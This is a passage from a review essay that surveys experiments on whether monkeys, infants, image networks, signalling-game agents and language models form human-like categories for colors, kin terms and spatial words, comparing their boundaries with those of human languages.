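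Earlier experiments conflicted. One found human-like color categories in macaques, but its comparisons between categories were easier than those within a category. Another found no boundary between blue and green in baboons. The new experiment covers the whole circle of hues, but its colors all have equal lightness and saturation, which rules out good examples of red and yellow, two of the colors on which human languages agree most. The comparison with people is also imperfect because most of the human data come from a version of the task in which people chose from a continuous ring of colors and got no feedback. English speakers who did the monkeys' version online showed a similar pattern to other English speakers, but each did too few trials for a full analysis.

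Garside and colleagues suggest that language aligns people's categories. Categories may instead follow the colors that matter in a community, whether or not anyone names them. In *Color categories in macaque monkeys acquired through long-term engagement*, Feibes, Loggia and colleagues (2026) trained two monkeys over nine years to associate twelve shapes with twelve colors (six hues at two levels of lightness), then gave them a matching task with 83 colors. One monkey completed 75,355 trials and the other 55,104. Each showed four to six biases, compared with two in monkeys without this training.

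This suggests that experience with colored objects can create color categories. But the two monkeys had biases in different places, and the analysis meant to distinguish categories from an uneven scale was inconclusive. If the biases reflect real categories, two animals of the same species drew different boundaries after years with the same set of objects. The same result in many animals would be evidence against the convergent abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that similar learners in similar environments reach similar concepts.

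### Infants before they know color words

Evidence from human infants suggests the opposite. In 2017, Skelton and four colleagues tested infants aged four to six months using a method described in *Infants look longer at colours that adults like*. They showed each infant one hue eight times to make it familiar, and then showed a new one. Infants tend to look longer at what seems new, so a long look suggests that the infant treats the second hue as a different kind of color. Separate groups of infants saw 13 different pairs of hues. According to *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects*, the results suggest that infants have categories for red, yellow, green, blue and purple, but not for pink.

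In *Cortical Representation of Color Categories in Prelingual Infants* (2016), Kuriki, Yang and colleagues used near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen in the brains of infants aged five to seven months while a display switched between two colors. Oxygen rose in areas toward the back and sides of the brain when the display switched between green and blue, but not when it switched between two greens that were equally far apart on the CIELAB scale.

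None of these infants could have learned the boundaries from words. But Garside and colleagues point out that they were all at least several months old and had already had much contact with human culture. A five-month-old doesn't know the word "blue" but may have spent most of its waking life among toys and clothes whose colors adults chose. Kuriki and colleagues' comparison also depends on CIELAB spacing colors evenly. If its spacing is as irregular as CIELUV's seems to be, the step from green to blue may have looked bigger than the step between the two greens.

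The infants' boundaries might also come from the way the eye encodes color. De Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, note that four of the five distinctions in the 2017 study can be explained by the contrasts that nerve cells use to send color from the eye to the brain. If so, macaques should have the same categories, because their cells are almost the same. Garside and colleagues considered this prediction before collecting their data, but the data did not support it. The remaining explanations for the infants' categories are something that human brains add to the signal from the eyes, or what infants see in their first months.

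### How stable the human boundary is

Before comparing a learner's boundary with the human one, researchers need to know how much the human boundary moves. Aizenman, Goll and colleagues (2026), in *Swiping colors in virtual reality*, measured this with a video game. In their first experiment, 20 people held two virtual swords, one blue and one green. Cubes with a colored stripe flew toward them, and they struck each cube with the sword that better matched its stripe. They made about 55 choices a minute and about 840 in each 16-minute block. On another day they did the same with pink and purple.

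In the first set of colors, seven hues ran from one sword's color to the other's, with the usual boundary in the middle. The researchers then shifted the set by removing the hue at one end and adding a new one at the other, and recolored the swords to match the new ends. The boundary between blue and green should have stayed where it was if people relied on a fixed boundary, or moved as far as the set did if they only compared each stripe with the swords. It moved part of the way, and so did the boundary between pink and purple. In a later experiment, the point where people switched swords moved in the same way among hues with no category boundary between them.

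Aizenman and colleagues conclude that color words play only a limited role in quick matching, and that people adjust to the range of colors they have just seen. Martinovic and colleagues had found a similar shift when Russian speakers named light and dark blues. So a small gap between a machine's boundary and a human one may exist only because the two tests used different ranges of color.

### Human categories that monkeys can learn

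Monkeys may lack shared color categories of their own and still learn human categories easily. In an experiment at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, three monkeys learned to sort pictures into two groups by a hidden rule, such as animate against inanimate. *Visual Categorization*, Wang's 2026 commentary on the experiment, connects it to Goodman's problem. If a learner finds out that a flamingo belongs in one group and a tuna in the other, the rule could be "bird or fish" or "flies or swims". How the learner sorts a penguin, a bird that swims, would show which rule it has adopted, so the researchers tested the monkeys on new pictures.

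The monkeys worked on more than ten rules over about 315,000 trials. They learned common ones within two or three days and applied them to new pictures, including kinds of objects they had not seen in training. When the researchers assigned pictures to the two groups at random, the monkeys learned more slowly and generalized poorly. They also failed to generalize a rule that separated objects from Eastern and Western cultures, which people found easy. Across all the rules, the monkeys behaved most like neural networks trained on images alone, while people behaved more like networks trained on images and text.

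The researchers rewarded the monkeys for following human categories, so the monkeys didn't form these categories unprompted. But the experiment does show that a division such as animate against inanimate is much easier for a monkey to find than an arbitrary one. This may be because so many visible features go with being alive that either half of a picture is often enough to tell. The color circle has no similar set of features to mark a boundary, because each hue shades into the next.

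Monkeys and people may still disagree about individual cases. On the animate rule, the monkeys leveled off at about 90 percent correct and did badly on odd pictures, such as a roast chicken, which the researchers counted as inanimate, or a coiled snake. Wang points out that learners can be equally accurate and still have different boundaries. For example, a network may classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant because it relies on texture, while people rely on shape.

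### A network trained to recognize objects

If color vision alone doesn't give monkeys shared color categories, people's categories might come from the tasks they use vision for. De Vries and colleagues tested this in 2022 by checking whether ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, divided colors into categories. The network had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object, but nobody had taught it any color names.

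They removed the network's last layer, which identifies the objects, and left the rest unchanged. Then they trained a new last layer to sort pictures of colored words into a few classes, such as six, each covering a narrow band of hues. Next they showed the network words in every hue and noted where its answers switched from one class to the next. They repeated this many times, moving the bands a little further along the spectrum each time. If the network represented hue as a smooth continuum, the switching points should have moved along with the bands.

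Most of the borders stayed roughly where they were. With between four and nine classes, the switches clustered at about seven places on the spectrum. The borders were not perfectly fixed, but by one measure the results overlapped by 74 percent with a simulation of fixed borders and by 48 percent with a simulation of borders that moved with the bands. Larger networks of the same family had similar borders.

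De Vries and colleagues checked the result with a second method. If a border is real, the network should learn to group two colors more easily when they are on the same side of it. The researchers started with 100 random sets of seven borders, measured how quickly the network learned the categories in each, and combined the best sets to make new ones. After about 40 rounds, the remaining borders closely matched those found by the first method, except for the border between green and turquoise.

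They also had ten people match colors to one of seven discs on a tablet, and shifted the colors of the discs just as they had shifted the bands. The human borders largely agreed with the network's. Both had narrow categories between red and yellow, and green was the broadest. But Aizenman and colleagues later found that people's borders move with the choices on offer, at least when people have to decide quickly.

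De Vries and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on the same photographs, but only to distinguish natural scenes from man-made ones. This network did not divide the spectrum in a human-like way, so the borders depend partly on the task. The researchers found that the mix of colors in the photographs explains part of the pattern, but neither those colors nor the network's design is enough to explain the borders.

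This is the best evidence in this group of experiments that human-like color boundaries can arise without color words. Humans still influenced the experiment, since people took the photographs and chose which 1,000 kinds of object to tell apart. The cameras also recorded red, green and blue light, a scheme that engineers designed around the human eye. The macaque results conflict with the theory that object recognition is enough to produce shared categories, because macaques recognize objects too, yet Garside and colleagues did not find such categories in them. Perhaps captive monkeys have too few objects to tell apart by color, which would fit the extra biases that Feibes and colleagues found after nine years of training. Or the two methods may measure different things, since the monkey experiment relies on memory errors and the network experiment on how a new layer generalizes.

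### Agents that invent words for colors

Communication might produce human-like boundaries even if seeing does not. To test this, researchers have neural networks, usually called *agents* in this setting, play games in which they must invent a vocabulary. In the 2021 experiment by Chaabouni and colleagues, one agent saw one of the 330 color chips from the World Color Survey (WCS) and sent another agent one of 1,024 possible words. The second agent saw that chip and a different one and had to guess which the word referred to. The researchers varied how similar the two chips could be, and 60 pairs of agents learned to succeed at least 95 percent of the time.

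The agents had enough words to give every chip its own name, but they used far simpler vocabularies. The most successful vocabularies had a complexity of 2.2 to 2.7 bits, while perfect success would have taken at least 3.1 bits in the easiest version of the game and 5.4 in the hardest. The vocabularies were simple largely because the agents had to send discrete words. When the researchers let them send more continuous signals during training, the vocabularies became more complex and eventually less efficient. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient color naming is a general property of communication with discrete symbols and does not depend on human biology.

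That conclusion is about efficiency, and the main results don't compare the agents' boundaries with human ones. A comparison in the supplement found some differences from human categories, as well as a shared tendency toward convex categories. Human biology was also part of the experiment, because the agents received the colors as CIELAB coordinates, which describe how colors look to people.

Carlsson and colleagues did compare boundaries. Each generation of their agents had one speaker and one listener. The new speaker learned from 300 examples of the previous speaker's color naming, then played a game with the listener, who had to pick the right chip from the whole chart. To test whether this process favors human categories, they started it from 302 color systems that were efficient but unlike any language in the WCS. On average, the normalized information distance (NID) to the most similar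 language fell from 0.38 to 0.25.

Learning and communication together moved the agents toward human boundaries, but not very far. The new average was only a little below 0.29, the researchers' threshold for calling a system unlike human ones. The vocabularies also became slightly more efficient. Some of the systems that agents built from scratch had no human counterpart. Of those with four words, 7 percent had no clear word for dark colors, a pattern that no language in the survey has.

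The results for three-word systems are more encouraging. Human languages with three color words are the exception to the match between human languages and the Information Bottleneck (IB) optimum. Most of the agents' three-word systems resembled the human ones, and a smaller group resembled the IB optimum. This suggests that human languages with three color words settled on a good system that was easy to reach as vocabulary passed from one generation to the next, even though a slightly better one existed.

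Like Chaabouni and colleagues, Carlsson and colleagues used CIELAB coordinates. They also rewarded near misses according to their distance from the correct color in those coordinates, so the agents had a direct reason to group colors that look similar to people. The agents saw each chip about as often as people need to talk about it under the IB model's assumptions.

Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, built more of the theory into the training. They argue that success at a task and general informativeness can require different boundaries. Suppose a passenger has only two words for telling an inattentive driver where the steering wheel is pointing. If the only goal is to keep the car on a straight road, the best words mean "straight" and "veering". If the driver has to work out the angle as accurately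 as possible, words that divide the circle into halves, such as left and right, are better.

Their agents therefore had to pick the right color out of two, let the listener reconstruct the color, and keep the vocabulary simple. As the researchers gradually increased the penalty for complexity, the agents moved from fine distinctions to coarse ones, producing a series of vocabularies. On average, a language in the WCS had an NID of 0.15 from the closest of these vocabularies. The agents thus matched human languages slightly better than the optimal IB systems did, for which the figure was 0.18. For agents that pursued only success at the task, using the standard method of sending words, it was 0.42.

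This score can't be compared directly with the 0.25 in Carlsson and colleagues' experiment, which looks much worse, because the two were measured in opposite directions. Carlsson and colleagues compared each artificial system with the nearest language, so a system that resembles no language makes their figure worse. Tucker and colleagues compared each language with the nearest artificial system, so their agents could have invented many vocabularies unlike any human one without affecting the score, as long as some other vocabulary was close to each language. Their result shows that agents trained in this way can reach human boundaries, not that they always do. The agents were also given CIELAB coordinates, the same estimate of communicative needs, and an explicit penalty for complexity. Carlsson and colleagues argue that the penalty may be unnecessary, since passing a vocabulary on to new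 learners already makes it simpler.

In all these games the agents start without a vocabulary. In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) studied agents that already use English color words. They trained the agents to reproduce English speakers' answers from about 12,400 rounds of a game in which one player describes one of three colors to a partner. The agents then played the game with each other, scored only on whether the listener picked the right color. The table shows averages over ten runs. Convexity runs from 0 to 1, and drift is the CIELAB distance between the agents' average color for a word and English speakers' average color for it.

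| Stage of training | Correct guesses | Convexity | Drift from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| After copying English speakers | 87% | 0.60 | 10 |
| After playing with one listener | 94% | 0.24 | 40 |
| After playing with 30 listeners | 92% | 0.31 | 49 |
| English speakers | – | 0.32 | – |

Playing the game made the agents better at communicating, but their categories became less like those of English speakers. With one listener, the categories became scattered, because two agents can agree on odd uses of a word that nobody else would understand. With 30 listeners, such agreements were harder to establish, and the categories became about as convex as human ones but moved even further from English. An agent's categories can therefore have a human-like shape and still have different boundaries from those in English.

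The drift was smaller when the agents had seen rare words more often at the start. With 30 listeners, it fell from 49 to 28 when the researchers repeated examples of rare words until each word had at least 200. The words still drifted, and nothing in the game rewarded the agents for keeping to English. The listeners' understanding of the words could also change along with the speaker's. Zhang and colleagues measured only the average color for each word, so their results don't show exactly how far the boundaries moved.

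Developers train many language models in a similar way, first on human text and then with rewards for success at tasks. The comparison is loose, since these agents were tiny and most language models don't have a partner that learns to accept their new usage. But the experiment shows that a system can start with human categories and lose them while its performance improves.

### Agents that invent kin terms

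Le and colleagues ran a similar game with relatives instead of colors. Two networks, a speaker and a listener, saw the same family tree of 33 people in five generations. The speaker took the role of one of these people, Alice or Bob, and had to refer to one of the other 32 with a single word from a vocabulary of 128. The listener had to pick that relative from six candidates, or from all 32 in the final test. The researchers repeated the training 50 times.

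The invented vocabularies came close to the best possible trade-off between complexity and information loss, closer than simulated speakers of English, Dutch, Spanish or Vietnamese whose listeners made random errors 1 percent of the time. As training went on, the agents used more words and lost less information. With more training, they would have made ever finer distinctions, so the researchers used the vocabularies from the point when the agents' accuracy was closest to that of human languages.

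These results don't show whether the agents invented anything like "uncle" or "cousin". Le and colleagues compared efficiency and accuracy, not categories, and by their measure even a vocabulary that groups relatives at random is efficient if the listener knows the speaker's habits. The similar accuracy isn't evidence of convergence either, because the researchers selected for it.

The agents also got a good deal of help from labels on each person in the tree. These gave the person's sex, whether it was the same as the speaker's, and whether the person was older or younger than the speaker and than the speaker's parent. The researchers chose the labels to match the basic notions in Kemp and Regier's earlier work on human kin terms. They left out relations such as "sibling", which the agents had to work out from links between parents and children. Even so, agents that see only a few human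 distinctions are likely to build their categories from them. A more informative test would measure the NID between the 50 invented vocabularies and the kin terms of real languages, then repeat the experiment without the labels for sex and age.

### Human assumptions in the games

The table lists what each group compared with human language and which human assumptions went into the game.

| Agents | Comparison with human language | Human assumptions |
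|---|---|---|
| Chaabouni and colleagues | Efficiency, with boundaries in a supplement | CIELAB coordinates |
| Carlsson and colleagues | Efficiency and boundaries | CIELAB coordinates, rewards for near misses, estimated human needs |
| Tucker and colleagues | Efficiency and boundaries | CIELAB coordinates, estimated human needs, a penalty for complexity |
| Zhang and colleagues | Convexity and the average color for each word | CIELAB coordinates, English words at the start |
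| Le and colleagues | Efficiency and accuracy | Labels for sex and relative age, training cut off at human accuracy |

All four color games use CIELAB, so their agents already find the same colors similar that people do. Among such agents, communication often leads to boundaries fairly close to human ones, especially if the agents also have to keep their vocabulary simple or pass it on to new learners. But the games, like the IB model of color, can't predict what agents with different sensors would do.

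## Language models asked to name colors, relatives and places

Language models learn from a vast amount of human text, which agents in signaling games usually lack. The simplest way to study a language model's categories is to ask it to name things. Its answers show how it responds to a particular question in particular words, but not which groupings it uses in other tasks. A model that sorts colors into English categories on request might use quite different ones when editing a photograph. Naming still matters because people give AI systems their instructions in words.

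### English color names

Imel and Zaslavsky tested 39 language models, dating from 2019 (GPT-2) to 2025, on the 330 color chips of the World Color Survey (WCS). They presented one chip at a time and asked the model to choose from 14 English words, the eleven basic color terms plus peach, lavender and maroon. Each model received the chip as three numbers, such as 0.74, 0.13 and 0.20 for a red. Models that accept pictures also received it as a colored square.

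No model reproduced the English system exactly, but Gemini 2.0 and the largest version of Gemma 3 came close. Larger models generally did better, as did models with *instruction tuning*, a later stage of training in which developers teach a model to follow requests. Many models without it, and some small models with it, produced no coherent categories. Llama 3.3 70B matched English poorly even though it was large and instruction-tuned.

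The developers of Olmo 2 32B released copies of the model from different points in its training, so Imel and Zaslavsky could check when its color naming improved. The match with English rose only slightly during the long first stage, on trillions of words of general text. It jumped after 1,000 steps of the second stage, on selected text that included examples of instructions. The model may have learned the English categories only then, or it may have learned them earlier and only then become able to answer the question. The second possibility has some support, because writing "rgb=" in front of the numbers could also improve a model's answers, even though it contains no information about where green ends and blue begins.

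Some models did not match English but grouped colors more like speakers of another language. Olmo 2 32B, and Qwen 2.5 VL 7B when it received pictures, produced maps resembling that of Mayoruna, an Amazonian language in the WCS. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that such models may have human-like color categories that differ from English ones. This is weak evidence, because the survey includes 110 languages and a model could resemble one of them by chance. When Carlsson and colleagues built artificial systems around random centers, 62 percent of them came within a normalized information distance (NID) of 0.29 of at least one language.

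When given CIELAB coordinates, even the four models that had done best produced much noisier categories. Pictures improved the smaller models' answers but did not help the larger models, and sometimes made their answers worse. The best models can therefore apply English color words to a screen code at least as well as to a visible color, although people do not learn the words from screen codes.

A fixed list of answers also hides the words a model would otherwise use. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) let six small *vision-language models*, which accept pictures as well as text, name colored squares freely. When limited to a single word, the models agreed with English speakers on 83 to 100 percent of the 111 squares that showed typical examples of basic colors. On the full set of 330, they agreed with two computer models of human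 color naming only 64 to 83 percent of the time. So they matched people better near the centers of color categories than near the edges, although people also disagree more with one another near the edges.

The researchers then allowed longer names and collected 100 answers for each of 957 colors. GLM-4.1V called a wide range of shades "blue", while Qwen 2.5 divided them into "light blue", "blue" and "dark blue". The models also named the same colors differently when they appeared on different objects. The researchers also compared four versions of one model that had the same visual component but language components of different sizes. The versions used different color words, so the names a model gives depend on more than its visual component.

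*Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) reports the reverse test, in which models picked a color for a word. The better models chose much the same colors as people for "banana" and "pumpkin". Other models picked green for "wheat" or pink for "ruby", and some gave the same blue for "apple" and "toad". The models approximated broad color categories but missed the finer distinctions on which people agreed.

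### Invented words passed down a chain

A model that names colors like an English speaker may simply have learned English. Imel and Zaslavsky used iterated learning to look for the models' own biases. Each learner in a chain sees only a few of the previous learner's answers and fills in the rest, so the category system gradually shifts toward the learners' biases.

Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish worked out in 2007 what such a chain reveals under ideal conditions. Suppose every learner has the same initial expectations, p(L), about which category system, L, is likely. After seeing examples d, the learner chooses a system with the probability given by Bayes' rule:

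p(L|d) = p(d|L) p(L) / p(d)

In the long run, each system then turns up as often as the learners initially expected, whatever system the chain started with. It is easy to check that a chain in this state stays there. If systems already turn up with frequency p(L), the examples drawn from them turn up with frequency p(d). The next learner will then choose L with an overall frequency, summed over all possible examples, of

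Σ p(L|d) p(d) = p(L)

Real learners need not follow Bayes' rule, and the details of the setup can affect the result. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik with words of quantity. Human languages favor *monotone* ones, such as "most". If most of the guests are asleep and another one dozes off, it is still true that most are asleep. Small neural networks learned such words slightly more easily, and this preference grew when networks learned from one another in chains of 300 generations. But monotone words took over consistently only for some settings of how much each generation learned from the one before.

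In the 2013 experiment by Jing Xu and colleagues, people formed 20 chains of 13 generations each. The first person in each chain learned made-up words that the researchers had assigned to colors at random. Four chains started with two words, four with three, and so on up to six. Each person then named all 330 color chips, and a sample of the answers became the lesson for the next person.

Imel and Zaslavsky copied this procedure with language models, using the same starting examples. The models had to learn the words from examples in their prompts, without any further training, which is called *in-context learning*. For a six-word system, the prompt contained 36 examples, each pairing three numbers with a word such as "Tovo" or "Feglu". It called the numbers "features" and never mentioned color. The model then labeled all 330 chips, with the examples and its last ten answers in its prompt.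 A random sample of its labels went into a fresh prompt for the next generation. The researchers also added a condition with 14 words.

They ran these chains with four large instruction-tuned models: Gemini 2.0, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B. In all four, the naming systems became more efficient and more similar to human ones over the generations. Most of the improvement came within about four generations, much as it does with people. The table shows where Gemini differed from the others.

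| Test of the chains | Gemini 2.0 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the final systems | Same range as human languages | Lower end of that range |
| Rotating the final systems around the hue circle | Clearly less efficient and less human-like | Less conclusive |
| Comparison with a simple sorting program, 14 words | More human-like than the program | Less human-like than the program |

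The rotation test checks whether the exact position of the boundaries matters, as it does for natural languages. The sorting program gives each color the label of the most similar example, based on their screen codes. It produces compact categories without optimizing for efficiency, so compactness alone can't explain Gemini's results, though it could explain much of what the other three models did.

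The other models may have reached simpler systems because of a bias toward simplicity or because they failed to retain the examples. Before each round of labeling, the researchers checked whether the model could repeat the labels it had just received. With two to six words, all four models repeated about 80 percent or more correctly. With 14 words and 84 examples, only Gemini reached that level, and only occasionally. Chains also collapsed to a single word more often when the model didn't have access to its recent answers, and 19 of 20 chains with still smaller models ended that way.

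### Bias or imitation

Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models are biased toward efficient categories and aren't just copying their training data. The labels were meaningless, the starting systems were random, and the chains with few words ended in broad categories that English doesn't name. A model that could only repeat English would have no obvious way to produce those categories.

But only the words were new to the models. Web pages often pair color names with numerical codes of this kind, so a model may recognize 0.86, 0.28 and 0.0 as a reddish orange even if the prompt doesn't mention color. If the other examples of "Feglu" include yellows and browns, the model may treat it as a word for warm colors, a category that people often write about. The final system would then resemble human ones because the model had learned human categories from text.

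The models' poor color naming from CIELAB coordinates makes this explanation more plausible. Imel and Zaslavsky measure efficiency with distances in CIELAB, so a learner that grouped nearby CIELAB coordinates should find efficient categories easily. Because the models had named colors so badly from CIELAB, they ran the chains only with screen codes. Running the same chains with CIELAB coordinates would be a good test, since a bias that works only with familiar codes is hard to separate from knowledge of those codes.

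Another useful test would be to check whether the new boundaries ever cross English ones. A model that only merges English categories can produce a single word for green and blue, as many languages have, but it would not split green between two words the way Berinmo does.

Imel and Zaslavsky tested one domain with no ready-made vocabulary, *Shepard circles*, which differ in size and in the angle of a single spoke. They used eight sizes and eight angles, for a total of 64 circles. Gemini had trouble when it received each circle as a pair of numbers. Their explanation is that probably no text on the internet connects such numbers with anything visible. When they used pictures instead, four chains with four invented words developed increasingly compact categories that depended on both size and angle.

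The circles are the best evidence against pure imitation, because there were no human names for the model to copy. But the researchers haven't yet measured whether the categories are efficient, and a program that only groups similar pictures would also make compact categories. The difficulty with number pairs suggests that imitation and a bias toward efficiency are each part of the explanation. The bias can't work until the learner has some sense of which things are similar, and for colors these models seem to get much of that sense from human text. A model without such text might have the same bias but draw different boundaries.

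A similar objection applies to the human chains, since the people in them already knew the color words of at least one language. Gemini's chains were also more efficient than the human chains and closer to the WCS languages, which would not be surprising for a model trained on text about color naming in many languages.

### Color words in several languages

Models that know English color words may apply English categories when they use other languages. For *Colour in Translation*, Mylonas, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected 70,052 freely chosen names for 600 colors from speakers of American English, British English, French, Greek and Himba. They calculated that covering all colors takes 47 names in American English, 32 in British English, 27 in French, 32 in Greek and seven in Himba. In August and September 2025, they asked Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4 to translate these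 names and then give the screen code of the best example of each translated word.

Claude translated the words fairly well. Its translations averaged 73 for American English, about 54 for French and Greek, and 29 for Himba, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many letter sequences a translation shares with the expected one. These scores somewhat understate the quality of the translations, because "dark blue" counts as largely wrong when the expected answer is "navy blue".

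The colors were much further off. On a scale where a difference of 10 is very large, Claude's examples were on average 17 to 19 units from the colors that speakers of the four European varieties named most consistently, and 28 units for Himba. Claude gave nearly the same color codes in every language. For English "blue", French *bleu* and Greek *ble*, it always gave the purest blue a screen can show, even though *ble* is only the darker of two basic Greek blues. Mylonas and colleagues conclude that Claude treats color categories as universal and fails to connect words with what speakers of each language see.

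The European results support only part of this conclusion. The error was about 17 units even for American English, so it can't come mainly from imposing English on other languages. Claude probably gave standard web codes, which are more vivid than the colors people consider typical. The extra ten units or so for Himba are better evidence of imposed categories. Himba *burou* covers the range of nine American English names, from light blue to dark teal, so its best example may not be close to the standard code for "blue".

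A single color code per word also doesn't show where the boundaries between words lie. When Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name color chips in Russian, it did use separate words for light and dark blue. So a model may divide colors as the language does when naming them, but still give a stock example when asked for a single example.

A more basic problem is that small models know few color words in most languages. Gomez-Villa and colleagues repeated their free-naming test in nine other languages and counted the names that every model used. There were 22 in Chinese and 21 in English, but only 13 in Spanish and six or seven in French, Italian and Portuguese. Mylonas and colleagues counted 27 names that French speakers need, so the models are missing words that French has. But one model with poor French is enough to lower the models' count, so it is weak evidence about the best models.

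### Relatives that English doesn't distinguish

Kin terms are a clearer test of whether English categories dominate, because researchers can specify a relative exactly. *Recognized but Not Produced* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) asked five models to write birthday greetings and wedding invitations in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. The English prompts spelled out the relationship, for example "father's elder brother", and a program checked whether the message contained an accepted term for it. The study also gave two of the models a multiple-choice test on the same relatives.

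| Model | Wrote an accepted term | Chose the right term from four |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 72% | – |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 49% | – |
| Sarvam-M | 40% | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 35% | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% | 78% |

GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6, both from 2026, did best. The models were much better at choosing the right term than at writing it, but this doesn't prove that they knew the terms and failed to use them. The wrong options were not closely related terms, so a rough idea of the meaning was often enough to choose correctly. Writing also required the right script. Llama 3.3, from 2024, wrote none of its 162 Korean messages in Korean letters, so it failed them all. The program also didn't count valid regional terms that were not on its list.

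In many of the mistakes, a model used one word for relatives who share a word in English. GPT-OSS-120B used *dadiji*, the Hindi word for a father's mother, for a mother's mother as well. It also used the word for a brother's daughter for a sister's daughter. Some of the hardest relatives to name were the men English speakers call "brother-in-law". Across all the models, only 4 percent of messages had an accepted term for a husband's sister's husband, 7 percent for a younger sister's husband and 20 percent for a wife's brother.

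English influence is one possible reason. Another is that a model falls back on whichever Hindi term is more common in its training text. In Hindi, the models' accuracy was on average 43 percentage points higher for relatives on the father's side than for the matching relatives on the mother's side. In Korean, the average difference was only 4 points, and for a parent's sister the models did much better on the mother's side. Some of this is noise, since accuracy in Tamil differed by 9 points even though four of the five pairs have the same word on both sides. The Hindi gap ranged from 90 points for GPT-OSS-120B to 3 points for GLM-5.1, so a model trained on many languages does not necessarily lose the distinction.

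The wording of a question can matter as much as the relationship in it. Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, gave four models from 2026 the same 500 family puzzles in two versions. In one version, a model might read that Ben is Eric's parent and Julia is Ben's sibling, and have to answer that Julia is Eric's aunt. The other version replaced "parent", "sibling" and "married" with invented words, each defined in the prompt in plain English.

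| Model | Familiar words | Invented words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65% | 29% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 97% | 70% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98% | 93% |

All four models did worse with the invented words, although the definitions gave them all the information they needed. Some of the loss may come from the longer prompts and unfamiliar notation. When Pashby let the models reason at some length before answering, the gap almost disappeared for the three smaller ones. In a harder set of puzzles, just listing the possible answers cut the gap for Gemma 4 31B from 36 points to 4.

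One prompt therefore can't show whether a model has the concept of an aunt. The model may answer correctly in familiar words because of associations between those words, and its mistakes with unfamiliar words may disappear if it has time to translate. Imel and Zaslavsky's invented color words removed the help that models get from familiar ones, which makes their chains a better test of bias than ordinary naming.

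### Behind, in front, this and that

Speakers of different languages can look at the same two balls and disagree about which one is in front. A ball has no front of its own, so speakers have to assign it one. English speakers treat it as if it were facing them, but use their own left and right. Tamil speakers also treat the ball as facing them, but use its left and right, which are the reverse of their own. Hausa speakers treat it as facing the same way they are. If a red ball is between the speaker and a blue ball, it is in front of the blue ball in English and Tamil but behind it in Hausa. If the red ball moves to the speaker's right of the blue ball, it is to the right in English and Hausa but to the left in Tamil.

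| Convention | Red ball farther away | Red ball nearer | Red ball on the speaker's left |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | behind | in front | left |
| Tamil | behind | in front | right |
| Hausa | in front | behind | left |

In *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested nine models on computer-generated pictures of such scenes. They moved the red ball around the blue one in steps of 10 degrees and asked each time whether it was, say, behind the blue ball from the camera's viewpoint. They measured how the probability of "yes" changed with the angle, rather than only counting correct answers. Six of the nine models followed the English convention when asked in English, and the other three had no clear preference.

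The same six models also preferred the viewer's perspective when the reference object had a front, as a car does, and the question didn't specify a viewpoint. English speakers usually do the same. But when the researchers explicitly asked for the viewpoint of the car, or of a woman standing in the scene, the models' accuracy was close to chance. People can switch perspective on request, so a model can match their default choice without sharing their concept of "left".

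Lee and colleagues then tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in 109 languages. They scored how far its answers were from each convention, with 0 for a perfect match. In Tamil, GPT-4o scored 40 against the English convention and 55 against the Tamil one. In Hausa, it scored 41 against the English convention and 53 against the Hausa one. In both languages, its answers were closer to the English convention. The Hausa result is a little less clear, since Hausa speakers sometimes accept the English reading, and the researchers used machine translation for the questions. They also left out compass directions, so the study doesn't cover languages such as Guugu Yimithirr.

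These errors are about words rather than boundaries. All three conventions divide the four main positions into the same groups (near, far, left and right) and differ only in the name for each group, so the NID between them is 0. The errors could still matter in practice, for example if a Hausa speaker's robot put a hot pan on the wrong side of a bowl. But they are easier to fix than a missing distinction, because a short rule can translate one convention into another.

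Unlike in the earlier cases, some models seem to miss the boundary itself when using the words for "this" and "that". In the earlier tabletop experiment, speakers of all 29 languages had a word they used mainly for things within reach. Watanabe, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Multilingual Ability to Use Spatial Deictic Expressions in Vision-Language Models*, recreated that table in pictures, with a disk at 25 centimeters, 1.5 meters or 2.75 meters. They tested two versions of Gemma 3 and two of Qwen3-VL, all from 2025, in Japanese, Korean, English and Chinese.

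Japanese speakers mostly use *kono* for the nearest disk, *sono* for the middle one and *ano* for the farthest. Qwen3-VL 32B chose *kono* most often at every distance, and the other three models chose *sono* most often at every distance. Of the 15 combinations of model and language with enough data, only two were closer to human usage than choosing every word equally often would have been: Qwen3-VL 8B in English and Qwen3-VL 32B in Chinese.

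The failure has several possible explanations. Some models could hardly describe the pictures. Depending on the model and language, they named the disk's color and shape correctly in only 12 to 50 of the 60 images. The researchers used a single prompt, which they machine-translated from English and then corrected by hand to include words such as *sono*. A model shown a picture of a table also has no arm to measure the distance by. People learn these words while reaching for things, and a model trained only on pictures and text may have little reason to divide space at arm's length.

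## What measurements inside trained networks show

A model's answers depend partly on how a question is worded, so researchers also examine the values a network computes before it answers. Most of this work uses pictures and nouns rather than concepts of color, kinship or space. It usually measures how similar a network's representations are to human ones, and these can be similar even if the concepts have different boundaries.

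### Distances and neighbors

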